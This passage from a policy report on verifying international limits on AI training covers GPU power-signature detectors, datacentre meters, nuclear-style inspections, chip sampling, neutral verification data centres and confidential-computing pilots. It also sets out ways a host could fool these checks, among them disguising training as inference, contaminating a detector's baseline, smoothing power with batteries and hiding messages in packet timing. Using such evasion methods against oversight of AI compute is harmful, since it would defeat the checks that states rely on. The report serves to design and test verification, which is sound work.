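Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference. They split the weight update into pieces, slowed the work down, mixed training with decoy inference, or mixed inference with a light form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% of the light training, depending on the model. An extra rule that looked for the dip in power raised the figure for light training to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so cheating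 this way would take more computing time.

These results come from one chip under laboratory conditions, and even 97% accuracy is too low for continuous use. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so a 3% error rate would mean about 500 wrong labels per chip per day. The verifier would also need physical access to the hardware, and probably a continuous presence on site.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that requires no examples of cheating. The verifier records a chip's supply current while it does its declared work and later raises an alarm if the current looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, the method caught all 188 periods in which Kimpson hid training by alternating it with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish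 a reliable rate, but if that rate held, probes on 20,000 chips would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. A random sample of 100 chips would still produce more than 250.

The method also depends on the first recording containing only declared work. The verifier uses part of that recording to decide how unusual a signal must be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of this part, the system no longer detected one type of hidden training at all, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. A joint team could watch the chips during the first recording, but it would have to be sure that they were running nothing else.

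### Measuring a whole data centre

One meter on a data centre's main power supply would be easier to install and protect than thousands of probes. It can help distinguish training from inference because the chips in a large training run usually work in step, calculating and then exchanging results in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle, whereas inference usually produces a more irregular pattern.

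*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to track the rhythm of training in a datacentre's power use, even when the speed of that rhythm drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only two power readings a second.

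They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked well was to vary how much work the chips did in each cycle. Its strongest version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a test that combined evidence from a whole day still caught 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, this version also needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

All the power data in this study was simulated because the equipment for a real test was not available. Some legitimate inference also has a regular rhythm, so a verifier could mistake it for training. An operator could also install batteries that smooth out the power draw, as some may already do to protect the electricity grid, and the verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. If the agreement allowed small training runs, the verifier could not tell from the rhythm alone whether a run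 was too large.

Total energy use gives only a rough idea of size. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the difficulty is that the energy cost of one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. Ignoring cooling and other overheads, the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out is:

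hidden work = declared work × (highest honest cost − lowest honest cost) ÷ lowest hidden cost

Suppose a declared operation can use between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one uses 1. A prover that does its declared work at 1 unit per operation can secretly do 40% more operations, if its chips have time. The meter would show the same total as if the prover had done only the declared work at 1.4 units per operation.

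Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that a prover could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's full capacity. If the same share applied to the 20,000-chip site, where each chip has a theoretical peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the prover could hide about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a month, twice the cap. A verifier with much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, could reduce the hidden share to 5.9%, and the prover would then need more than three months to reach the cap. Such meters cannot reveal the details of a computation, as UN Scientific Advisory Board members have warned, but they can make a false declaration harder to sustain.

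### Could every country see the raw data?

The test-ban network can give every member its raw data partly because there is so little of it, just over 30 gigabytes on an average day. Probes like Kimpson's on all 20,000 chips would generate that much in about four seconds. A single meter for the whole site would produce very little data, so volume would be a problem only for the more detailed probes.

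Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because recordings from close to a chip may reveal far more that a host needs to hide than seismic recordings do. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used such signals to recover the design and weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. A host would be unlikely to send these recordings to nineteen governments. The shared body could keep them on site and release only the results, but then governments could not repeat the analysis. As a compromise, all the governments could receive the slow readings from the main meter, while a joint team examined the detailed ones in a secure room.

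### Training spread over many sites

If a state split the secret 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example among ten buildings, each would draw only about 1 megawatt, well below the level that satellites can reliably detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies training split across sites in this way as a growing difficulty in finding hidden data centres.

More sensors do not solve this problem the way they do for nuclear tests. Many seismic stations record the same explosion, so analysts can combine their signals to locate it. The ten buildings produce ten separate weak signals, and twenty countries looking at the same unremarkable roof learn little more than one country would. Meters inside each building might still detect the rhythm of training, but the verifier could install them only in buildings it already knew about.

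Shared data would be more useful if they showed another connection between the buildings. For example, the same company might have bought cooling equipment for all ten, or their electricity use might have risen in the same week. Neither pattern would prove that the buildings contained AI chips. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A shared centre could help inspectors decide which data centres to visit first.

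## Could one inspectorate check data centres in many countries?

One inspectorate, the IAEA, already checks nuclear sites across most of the world. In 2024, it applied safeguards in 190 states to verify that they were not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its staff carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. In the twenty-state example, data centre inspectors would work mainly in five countries, but they would be looking for a violation that leaves much less physical evidence.

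### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its material much as a warehouse keeps accounts of its stock. The accounts give the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material. The IAEA receives them and compares them with what its inspectors count and measure at the plant. The basic sum is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

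At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the recorded and measured amounts rarely match exactly, because every measurement has a small error. Inspectors have to decide whether a gap is too large to come from measurement error. Chips would be easier to account for, since inspectors can count them one by one.

Inspectors can't be at every plant all the time, so they leave seals and cameras behind. One common seal is a wire loop with a small metal cap that has a unique pattern inside. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors can usually assume that nobody has opened the container, so they don't need to measure its contents again. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

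About once a year, analysts compare each state's reports with inspectors' findings and outside information, such as news coverage and tips from other governments. Krawec considers this cross-checking the main reason the system works. A state that falsifies its accounts must also make the other evidence match.

The IAEA can conclude that a state's declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use. It can also conclude that the state has no undeclared material, but only if the state has accepted an extra protocol giving inspectors wider access. According to a 2026 EU statement, the agency has reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. An AI inspectorate would probably also find it easier to check declared sites than to rule out hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to control known data centres even under a low cap, if necessary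 by cutting the power to every chip, but they are much less confident about finding hidden data centres.

All of this depends on inspectors having access to sites. In March 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had not seen Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium since the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so it could not assure the board that Iran had not diverted them. The IAEA (2026) later said that fighting had stopped all its field checks in Iran in February, and that by June it had managed one inspection, at the Bushehr power plant.

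Many countries with very little nuclear material signed agreements that spare them most inspections. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about states that still use the original version of these agreements, even though nobody suspects them. The fifteen states without large data centres might ask for a similar exemption. This would save many visits, but the inspectorate could not then vouch for those states, and a host that wanted to hide chips might send them there.

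### When two inspectorates share the work

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community, has its own inspectors. IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* describes how IAEA inspectors used to watch Euratom's inspectors work at some plants and form joint teams with them at others. This often meant sending two people to do one job. In 1992, the two agreed that one person should do each job, using methods and instruments that both organisations had approved. Extra quality checks still let each organisation reach its own conclusion. They now also share some equipment costs. IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced that the agency would extend a more streamlined form of inspection to all EU states that have significant nuclear activities but no nuclear weapons.

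Argentina and Brazil started with much less trust. Both had run secret uranium enrichment programmes under military governments. In 1991, they set up a joint agency, ABACC, in which Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. The IAEA uses ABACC's work but must reach its own conclusions. In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. The IAEA eventually agreed to inspect the pipes and valves around them instead, since it mainly needed to know how much uranium went in and came out.

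ABACC is probably the closer model for the United States and China, because each would want its own people inside the other's data centres. An international inspectorate could then check both countries' inspections on behalf of the other eighteen states in the example. Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels, but a host could not do the same with its chips, because inspectors would need to read the numbers on them.

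### Why chemical inspectors send samples to several laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces a worldwide ban on these weapons, has at least two laboratories in different countries analyse any sample its inspectors need to send abroad. The inspectors split the sample between the laboratories and also send control samples whose contents they know. The inspected state can keep a portion and do its own analysis.

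Any laboratory in a member state can apply to do this work. Applicants usually begin with a basic competency test and then must do well in several further rounds, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. An accredited laboratory must normally prove its competence again every calendar year (OPCW, 2026). In the environmental test, chemists have 15 days to identify any suspected weapons compounds in six samples. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* says that a laboratory needs at least two A grades and one B over three years to stay accredited. There is a separate test for blood and other biomedical samples (OPCW, 2025).

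A laboratory that fails can have its accreditation suspended or withdrawn, and it receives no more real samples in the meantime. In August 2024, the OPCW (2024) listed 30 accredited laboratories in 25 countries, so a state that distrusts one can turn to another.

AI inspectors could copy this system to examine chips for tampering. They can't split a chip, but they could take several from the same rack and send them to laboratories in different countries. They could test the laboratories by including chips that the inspectorate had secretly altered. Finding enough laboratories would be harder than in chemistry, since few countries have the equipment to examine the most advanced chips, and several of those countries would be major parties to the agreement. Digital records are easy to copy for several laboratories, but each copy increases the risk of a leak, so the records may need to be analysed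 in a jointly controlled facility.

### Which of the IAEA's tools would work for AI?

Krawec matched 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI models and compute. For each tool, she asked how technically difficult it would be, whether it would require countries to cooperate, who would support it, and how soon it could start.

She rated a database of public information highly. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for the countries they cover. An AI version could record model releases, patents and shipments of computer hardware. Independent researchers could start one without permission from any government or company, but it would contain only public information.

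Voluntary reporting received a medium rating. Some states give the IAEA more information than required, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often. AI developers already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add summaries of the compute they used. Such reporting depends on the developers' goodwill, and a company breaking the rules would presumably leave out the evidence.

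Krawec gave a low rating to the inventory list, the basis of nuclear accounting. The AI version would be a confidential list of all the chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. The low rating reflects present politics rather than usefulness, because no international body currently has the authority to demand one. If the twenty states signed their agreement, they could create that authority, and the inventory would become more useful than either of the higher-rated tools.

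Tools that measure nuclear material are the least transferable to data centres. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can find tiny particles of enriched uranium on the cloths even if enrichment stopped long before. A forbidden training run leaves no such residue in the building, and the operator can erase the run's records.

Seals would only partly work. A container of spent nuclear fuel can stay shut for years, but data-centre engineers often need to open servers. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, engineers at a site with 20,000 chips would break a seal about three times a day.

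### An inspection from declaration to challenge visit

Inspectors could start with the tools they already have. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main drawback of physical inspection is that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. A physical inspection of the 20,000-chip data centre from the earlier example might go as follows.

First, the host declares the building's address, its power supply, and the identifier and position of every chip. The inspectorate checks the declaration against the shared chip register for duplicates and missing deliveries.

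A team then visits, counts the servers and picks chips at random from the declaration. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out what to check on each chip. The serial number should match the one requested, which shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. If the chip keeps a log of its work, inspectors copy the log. They also look for physical damage, because most ways of defeating a chip's security leave marks that are very hard to hide.

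Inspectors should choose the chips and handle them personally. A host that controlled both steps could show the inspectors the same chips twice or put false labels on old ones.

After the count, the team seals the servers and photographs the seals. When a chip fails, an engineer may break the seal on camera, but must record the replacement and keep the old chip for the inspectors. The next team can focus on servers whose seals have changed.

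Cameras at the entrances show whether anyone has removed equipment. START I, the arms control treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, used a stricter method. Its inspectors lived beside certain missile plants and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Missiles need large vehicles, but a server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg and fits in a van, so guards at a data centre would have to search almost everything that left.

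Inspectors return at unpredictable times with a new random list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short notice to prevent a cover-up. Alternatively, owners could send chips to the inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study of how the United States could enforce its export controls, proposes that officials pick random serial numbers and give the owner a short deadline to send in those chips. Spare chips could replace them in the meantime, and a missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit. Shavit suggests sending chips to a neutral inspection site after their data storage is removed. Sending chips away would suit hosts that don't want foreigners in their buildings, but it proves only that the owner can produce the chip. With a week's notice, the chip could have come from a secret site on another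 continent.

The last step is a challenge visit, which one party demands because it suspects a breach, perhaps at an undeclared site. OPCW members can demand one at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. To prevent abuse, the OPCW's executive council can stop the visit by a three-quarters vote, and the host can cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation. No member asked for a challenge visit in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the political cost of accusing another state and finding nothing. An AI agreement could make such visits more routine by giving each party a small yearly quota that it is expected to use.

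Inspectors who arrived within twelve hours would be able to catch a large site. A host with 10,000 hidden H100s would need to remove about 1,250 servers weighing 160 tonnes in total, and the cooling plant would still be there. A small site would be harder to catch, because a host could load 100 chips into one lorry.

### How many chips do inspectors need to check?

Checking all 20,000 chips at every visit would be slow and, for most purposes, unnecessary. Suppose that a share *f* of them break the rules, because they are missing, have false serial numbers or show signs of tampering. A chip chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all sound is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one bad chip therefore follows the same formula as the random checks on traffic records:

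1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

To be 95% sure of finding one, inspectors need (1 − *f*)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. If 1% of the chips are bad, that means:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

So they need to check 299 chips, almost regardless of the site's size. The formula assumes that inspectors could pick the same chip twice. If they never repeat a chip, the exact answer falls to 296 for a site with 20,000 chips and 258 for one with 1,000. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA also uses an approximation.

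The 1% in this example is arbitrary. The IAEA instead starts from the smallest amount of material that would matter, which for plutonium is 8 kg, and calculates how likely inspectors are to find at least one false item if a state has taken that much. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency repeats this calculation for different ways of cheating, from emptying a few containers to taking a little from many.

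For AI, the amount that matters is computation, which depends on time as well as the number of chips. A secret training run lasting a year would need about 800 chips to reach the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is 4% of the site's chips, so inspectors would need to sample only 74 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. A lower cap would require a larger sample.

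Inspectors may also miss tampering when they check a chip. If they notice it only half the time, they need to check 598 chips instead of 299 in the 1% case. A sample of any size will also miss chips that the host left off the list.

Now suppose that all five host states have 20,000 chips each. Pooling does not reduce the number of chips that inspectors must check in each host. If a joint team spread one sample of 299 chips across all five, it would check about 60 in each and would have only a 45% chance of detecting a host that cheated with 1% of its chips. The team therefore has to check 299 chips in every host, or 1,495 in total. If each state instead verified the others alone, they would need 95 separate inspections and 28,405 checks for each to have the same confidence.

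A joint team also has an advantage if the hosts cheat together. Suppose the 800 chips are spread evenly among the five hosts, so that each contributes 160, or 0.8% of its chips. A sample of 74 chips in one host would find one of these less than half the time, but the five samples together would find one about 95% of the time, provided that someone combined the results.

The nineteen other states all rely on the same sample of chips, so a host that learned the list in advance or bribed the person who drew it up could deceive them all at once. Each state could therefore submit a secret random number, and a public formula could combine these numbers to choose the chips, so that no state could steer the choice alone.

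### What has changed since Shavit's proposal

Shavit was the first to work out in detail how sampling could be used to check the training of AI models. In his plan, a chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Owners also keep records of each training run, and inspectors check that these records explain the snapshots. A chip used in a training run for 30 days would have a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot. Allowing for chips that hold none raises the required sample in the 1% example from 299 chips to 314.

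He calculated that it would take 771 checks a year to find runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 100,000 chips, with 90% probability and within a month of the runs ending. For ten million faster chips worldwide, he estimated 232,000 checks and about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about 20 million advanced AI chips. If they were all as fast as he assumed, the same plan would need roughly 470 inspectors.

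Later work has answered some of the questions Shavit left open. He knew of no simple way to tell training from other kinds of work. Power measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp can now partly do this, though only in a laboratory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains how owners could send in chips for inspection without much disruption. Koopmanschap and Barten have estimated how small a site can be before satellites are likely to miss it.

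His plan for snapshots has made less progress. It requires chips with secure logging software. Many existing chips lack this software, and there are many more of these now than in 2023. Until chips have it, a physical inspection can show that a chip is present and intact but reveals little about how it has been used.

### Inspecting data centres or inspecting regulators

International inspectors could verify an agreement directly, by examining the chips, or indirectly, by checking only the national regulator. Indirect verification would need fewer visits to sensitive sites and would give hosts less reason to fear spies.

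Certification is one form of indirect verification. Wasil and colleagues mention a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Auditors would check whether a country has suitable laws, enough trained inspectors and a record of acting on their findings. Other members would restrict trade in AI products and parts with countries that failed. Similarly, the UN's aviation agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines and leaves those governments to inspect the aircraft.

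Certification can reveal an underfunded regulator or a law with a large loophole, neither of which an inspector counting chips would notice. It could also help a country improve its oversight. But auditors see mostly what the regulator shows them, and if a government has ordered a secret training run, its regulator may not know about it or may be helping to hide it.

In peer review, officials from other governments do the checking. The Financial Action Task Force sends experts from several countries to assess how well a member prevents money laundering. They read its laws, interview officials and banks, and look at results such as prosecutions and confiscated money. All members discuss the report before publication. The organisation also publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere are often more cautious about doing business with them.

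Peer reviewers usually understand the practical problems of regulation, and governments may accept criticism more readily from colleagues. But reviewers may go easy on an ally, or on a country that will soon review them. Peer review is also slow. The current round of money-laundering reviews is meant to take about six years, while 10,000 chips could reach the 10²⁵ cap in a month.

Direct inspection produces evidence that does not depend on the host government's honesty. But inspectors see only the places they can enter, and a site that passes inspection may break the rules later. Inspectors may also miss a general weakness, such as a regulator that never follows up on missing chips.

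How much direct inspection an agreement needs depends on whom the parties suspect. If they mainly worry about reckless companies, certification might be enough, because each government has its own reasons to catch them. The United States and China would worry mainly about each other's governments. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

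The twenty states could combine the methods according to the size of each data centre. A joint team would inspect every site with enough chips to break the cap, and certified national regulators would inspect the rest. To check the regulators' work, the team could revisit a random selection of the sites they had approved. By the same formula, if 5% of a regulator's approvals were false, 59 repeat visits would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

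## How would a jointly controlled verification data centre work?

Physical inspections reveal little about what a chip has calculated. Harack and colleagues propose that computers in a neutral data centre examine the prover's code, training data and model to find this out without exposing the prover's secrets. A third country or an international institution would run the building, while the prover and the verifier would both inspect it, monitor it and share physical control. Normally, nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed.

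The aim is for a prover to keep its calculations secret but still prove later exactly what they were. No existing system achieves this, though Harack and colleagues think that current hardware could come close. They planned for difficult conditions, in which armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must also cover.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose one of the five host states declares a training run just below the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. During the run, equipment in its data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the successive versions of the model, and sends them to the verifiers. If the state later changed even one number in a file, the file would no longer match its commitment.

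The prover keeps the files and later sends encrypted copies to the neutral data centre. Verifiers would want them quickly, to shorten the time a breach could go unnoticed, but the prover might prefer to wait until some of its secrets were out of date. If the building has no outside connections, couriers can carry the files and the decryption keys separately. Computers inside recalculate the commitments and compare them with the ones the verifiers already hold. If the two sets match, the files are the ones the prover committed to during the run.

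In a stricter version, the prover's data centre locks the finished model with two keys, one from each side. The prover then can't use its model until the check is over and the verifier hands over its key. This gives the prover a strong reason to clear up doubts quickly, but it also lets the verifier delay a rival's model.

Both sides read the code that will check the files, and it runs only if both approve. Either side may need to hide part of its material, such as the prover's training method or the verifier's test questions. The other side can then run its own tests on the hidden part without reading it.

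The approved code runs under confidential computing, so neither side sees the other's data. Only a result that both sides agreed to release leaves the building, such as a yes or no on whether the run stayed under the cap. This strictly limits leaks through the results, since a thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most a thousand bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. Finally, the machines wipe their memory, and both sides confirm that nothing remains.

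This procedure works only for rules that a computer can check using digital files. It is much less suitable for an AI system that uses the internet while it runs, because the verifier could not reliably recreate what the system found there, and the system could have sent data out through the same connection.

### Repeating part of a training run

Matching commitments show that the prover has not changed its files since the run, but it could have committed to false files in the first place. The most direct test is to repeat some of the training and see whether the result is the same.

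Suppose the prover saves snapshots of the model that divide the training run into 100,000 equal segments. Once it has committed to every snapshot, the parties choose 150 segments at random. For each one, the neutral data centre loads the segment's starting snapshot, trains it with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

At the chip speed assumed earlier, the whole run takes 6.9 million chip-hours. Repeating 150 segments takes about 10,400 chip-hours, or 0.15% of the original compute, so a neutral data centre with 500 similar chips could finish in less than a day. If the prover falsified 2% of the segments, the formula used for sampling chips gives a 95% chance that the 150 include at least one falsified segment.

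Rarer falsification is much harder to catch. If the prover falsified only 0.1% of the segments, the chance of catching it would fall to 14%, and the verifier would have to repeat about 3,000 segments, or 3% of the run, to bring it back to 95%. A prover might need to falsify only one segment. For example, it could train a better model in secret and swap it in between two snapshots. The sample would include that segment only 0.15% of the time.

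Such a swap would probably change the model far more than one segment of training normally does. The checking code could therefore measure the change in every segment and rerun the segments that changed the model most, but it would need all the snapshots. At one terabyte each, they would fill 100 petabytes. The prover could keep every tenth snapshot and rebuild the others on request, but only if its software repeated calculations exactly, because a rebuilt file that differed by one digit would not match its commitment.

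Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different last digits. The checking code may have to accept small differences, and a prover could try to hide false work within them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists a related unsolved problem: how to detect code and data that a prover has designed to pass partial repeats.

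Repeating segments also cannot reveal a run that the prover never declared, because the verifier has no segments to choose from.

### Commitments made by the chips

The scheme depends on commitments that the prover can't fake. One way to get them is to use confidential computing on the AI chips themselves, with each chip including the commitments in the certificate it signs for each job. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer this feature, so Harack and colleagues see potential for rapid use on an important share of the world's AI compute.

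Two pilots have tried confidential computing on AI tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes one from 2024, in which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its secret models. The institute's test data were five rows from a biology dataset. Each side also provided an imitation of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both sides approved the code, and an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud ran it. The researcher received the results, and the protected system then deleted what remained and shut down.

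The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to do. The pilot showed that two organisations could approve a test together and complete it, but not that the system could protect valuable secrets, because it held none and the researcher could see the model's design.

Harack's April 2026 claim that this approach could be "applied at scale today" seems too optimistic. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, security features still had to be built after the 2024 pilot, which did not reach its central goal of protecting both sides' real secrets.

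A second pilot came closer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outside organisations had tested a Google model with questions that Google could not see, while the testers could not see the model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions.

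Trask and colleagues also describe a way to hide code so that the other side doesn't have to trust it blindly. The hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But in this pilot, rewriting Google's software to fit the list would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also could not rebuild some parts of the system's software to confirm that they matched the published version.

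The larger problem for a treaty is that Google ran the cloud, owned the model under test and used its own services to check the chip's signature. Confidential computing is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. Cooperating companies and institutes may accept Google holding all these roles, but China would be unlikely to accept an American prover checking its own certificate. Neither pilot tested a neutral building, a model spread over many machines or commitments to an earlier training run. The next trials may fill some of these gaps, and the US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' data.

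The weakest point against a hostile government is that the prover owns the chips and can tamper with them in private. Nvidia did not design Hopper's confidential computing to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack and colleagues also cite evidence that measuring a chip's power use a thousand times a second can reveal data despite this protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that owners would have to replace the hardware if its built-in cryptography became obsolete. Older chips have no such protection.

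### Commitments made on the cables

The alternative is to leave the AI chips alone and put inspected devices on the network. These would record the traffic for the prover and send only commitments to the verifier. Since the devices do a narrow job, engineers could build them with older, simpler chips that both sides can examine. They would also work with AI chips that lack confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think such equipment might take as little as several months of concentrated effort to design, build and install, but they say the cost and difficulty of using it on a large scale are unknown.

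Because of the volume of data, the devices would probably monitor only the cables into each rack and into the building, so they would not see the calculations themselves. A prover might also hide information in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp. The verifier would also have to be sure that no other signal could leave the building, including radio signals from a transmitter small enough to smuggle in.

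Cankaya and colleagues worked out the most detailed version of this approach, also known as the Glass Perimeter. Their main concern is that neither side would trust a processor supplied by the other, so they use passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre between two cables. A splitter has no electronics in which a spy could hide a program. One splitter sits on the line that carries commitments out to the verifier, so the prover can check that nothing else is leaving with them.

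Another part of the device removes ways for the prover to hide a message to the outside. It changes the exact timing of data packets and rewrites some of their technical labels. Some of these labels have to be unpredictable for security reasons, so the two sides generate random numbers together, in a procedure like a coin toss.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. They want the design to work in data centres with 100,000 chips or more. But the design is a specification, and they report no test of a working device, so nobody yet knows whether one could handle the traffic in a data centre that size or withstand a serious attack.

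Even a working device would solve only part of the problem. The design is mainly for data centres that answer customers' questions, where it makes smuggling results out without leaving a record harder. It does not directly stop a forbidden training run inside the data centre. Customers' questions can also contain hidden messages, because people may write whatever they like. Others would still have to guard the buildings, repeat the calculations and decide whether the calculations were within the rules.

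Confidential computing is closer to practical use, at least for checking companies. Network devices are less developed but look more promising for rival governments, which could inspect them much more thoroughly than an advanced AI chip. A data centre could also use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems. With either method, the neutral data centre would still rely on confidential computing to examine the files.

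### Who guards the building?

Each side would feel safest with the neutral data centre on its own territory and would object to the other hosting it. Harack and colleagues suggest putting it in a country not closely aligned with either. They compare local control of the site to that of an embassy, which its own government guards on foreign soil. For example, an entrance might open only when guards from both sides unlock it. With nineteen verifiers, the parties would also need rules for who holds the keys.

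The data centre's guards, like an embassy's, could not stop the host state's army. The host could seize the machines, any unencrypted data in use, and perhaps the verifiers' secret tests. Each side might therefore keep the right to wipe or even destroy the memory without the other's permission. But a prover about to fail a check could use this right to stop it. The parties could then repeat the check elsewhere, since the prover would still have its files and the verifiers would still have the commitments. The agreement could require the prover to cooperate with the repeat check.

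The host would gain little by seizing the 500 H100s, which would cost $15 million at $30,000 each and add little to its military power. Its main leverage would come from being able to interrupt the work. It could cut off the electricity, refuse entry to staff or delay spare parts, and if this were the only site, checks on all five provers would stop. The host might use that threat to win concessions on other issues.

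Using several sites in different countries would weaken a host country's threat to interrupt the work. With four sites of equal size, one host could interrupt only a quarter of the work, and the other sites could take over if they had spare capacity. A state that disputed a result could also ask a second site to repeat the check. However, each extra site is another building to protect. If all the sites received the same files, a thief would need to break into only the least secure one.

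### When people would look at the data

If automatic checks are inconclusive, or a verifier suspects something that the approved code doesn't test, the parties could let human assessors into the neutral data centre. Assessors could also fill gaps while the automatic tests are still being developed. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in controlled rooms, which provides some precedent.

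Human assessors are most useful for short documents, such as a plan for how a developer will run a model, because nobody can read a training dataset that fills thousands of disks. The prover would have to agree to what the assessors see. Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessors report only one bit, compliant or not compliant, which they could signal with a flag visible from far outside the building.

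Since assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might live and work in an isolated place for years, though Harack and colleagues doubt this would work in most situations. This arrangement could be slightly easier if assessors saw the most sensitive material early in their term and did less sensitive work afterwards.

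It makes sense to reserve human assessors for disputes that might otherwise end the agreement. If they examined every training run, the prover would face the risk it built the neutral data centre to avoid.

### Moving working chips to neutral ground

Besides using a neutral data centre to check other people's work, states could put some of their own AI chips there to train and run models. Harack and colleagues claim four advantages for this larger version.

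The checking could take place on machines in the same building, so models and data would never have to leave it. This would make the system simpler and give hackers fewer opportunities. Verifiers would also probably trust a jointly controlled building more than one run by the prover, whatever assurances the prover gave.

The other two advantages come from concentrating the chips. If states moved work into a few large neutral sites, verifiers would have fewer data centres to watch, so verification should cost less. A state that left the agreement would also risk losing its chips at those sites, so putting chips there would show that a state intended to stay. Rival states could move their chips gradually and at the same pace, so that neither took a much greater risk than the other.

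These advantages apply only to the chips that states move. A government could send 20,000 chips to neutral ground and still train a forbidden model at home. Having fewer sites would also make each one more important to protect. A site with 20,000 H100s would hold $600 million worth of chips, so seizing it would be far more tempting than seizing a small one used only for checks. The host would have more leverage if businesses and public services depended on those chips every day.

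Armed forces would probably be the last to move their work there, because they would have to assume that a crisis could cut them off from their computers when they needed them most. The larger version therefore seems better suited to civilian work, at least at first.

### Security problems that nobody has solved

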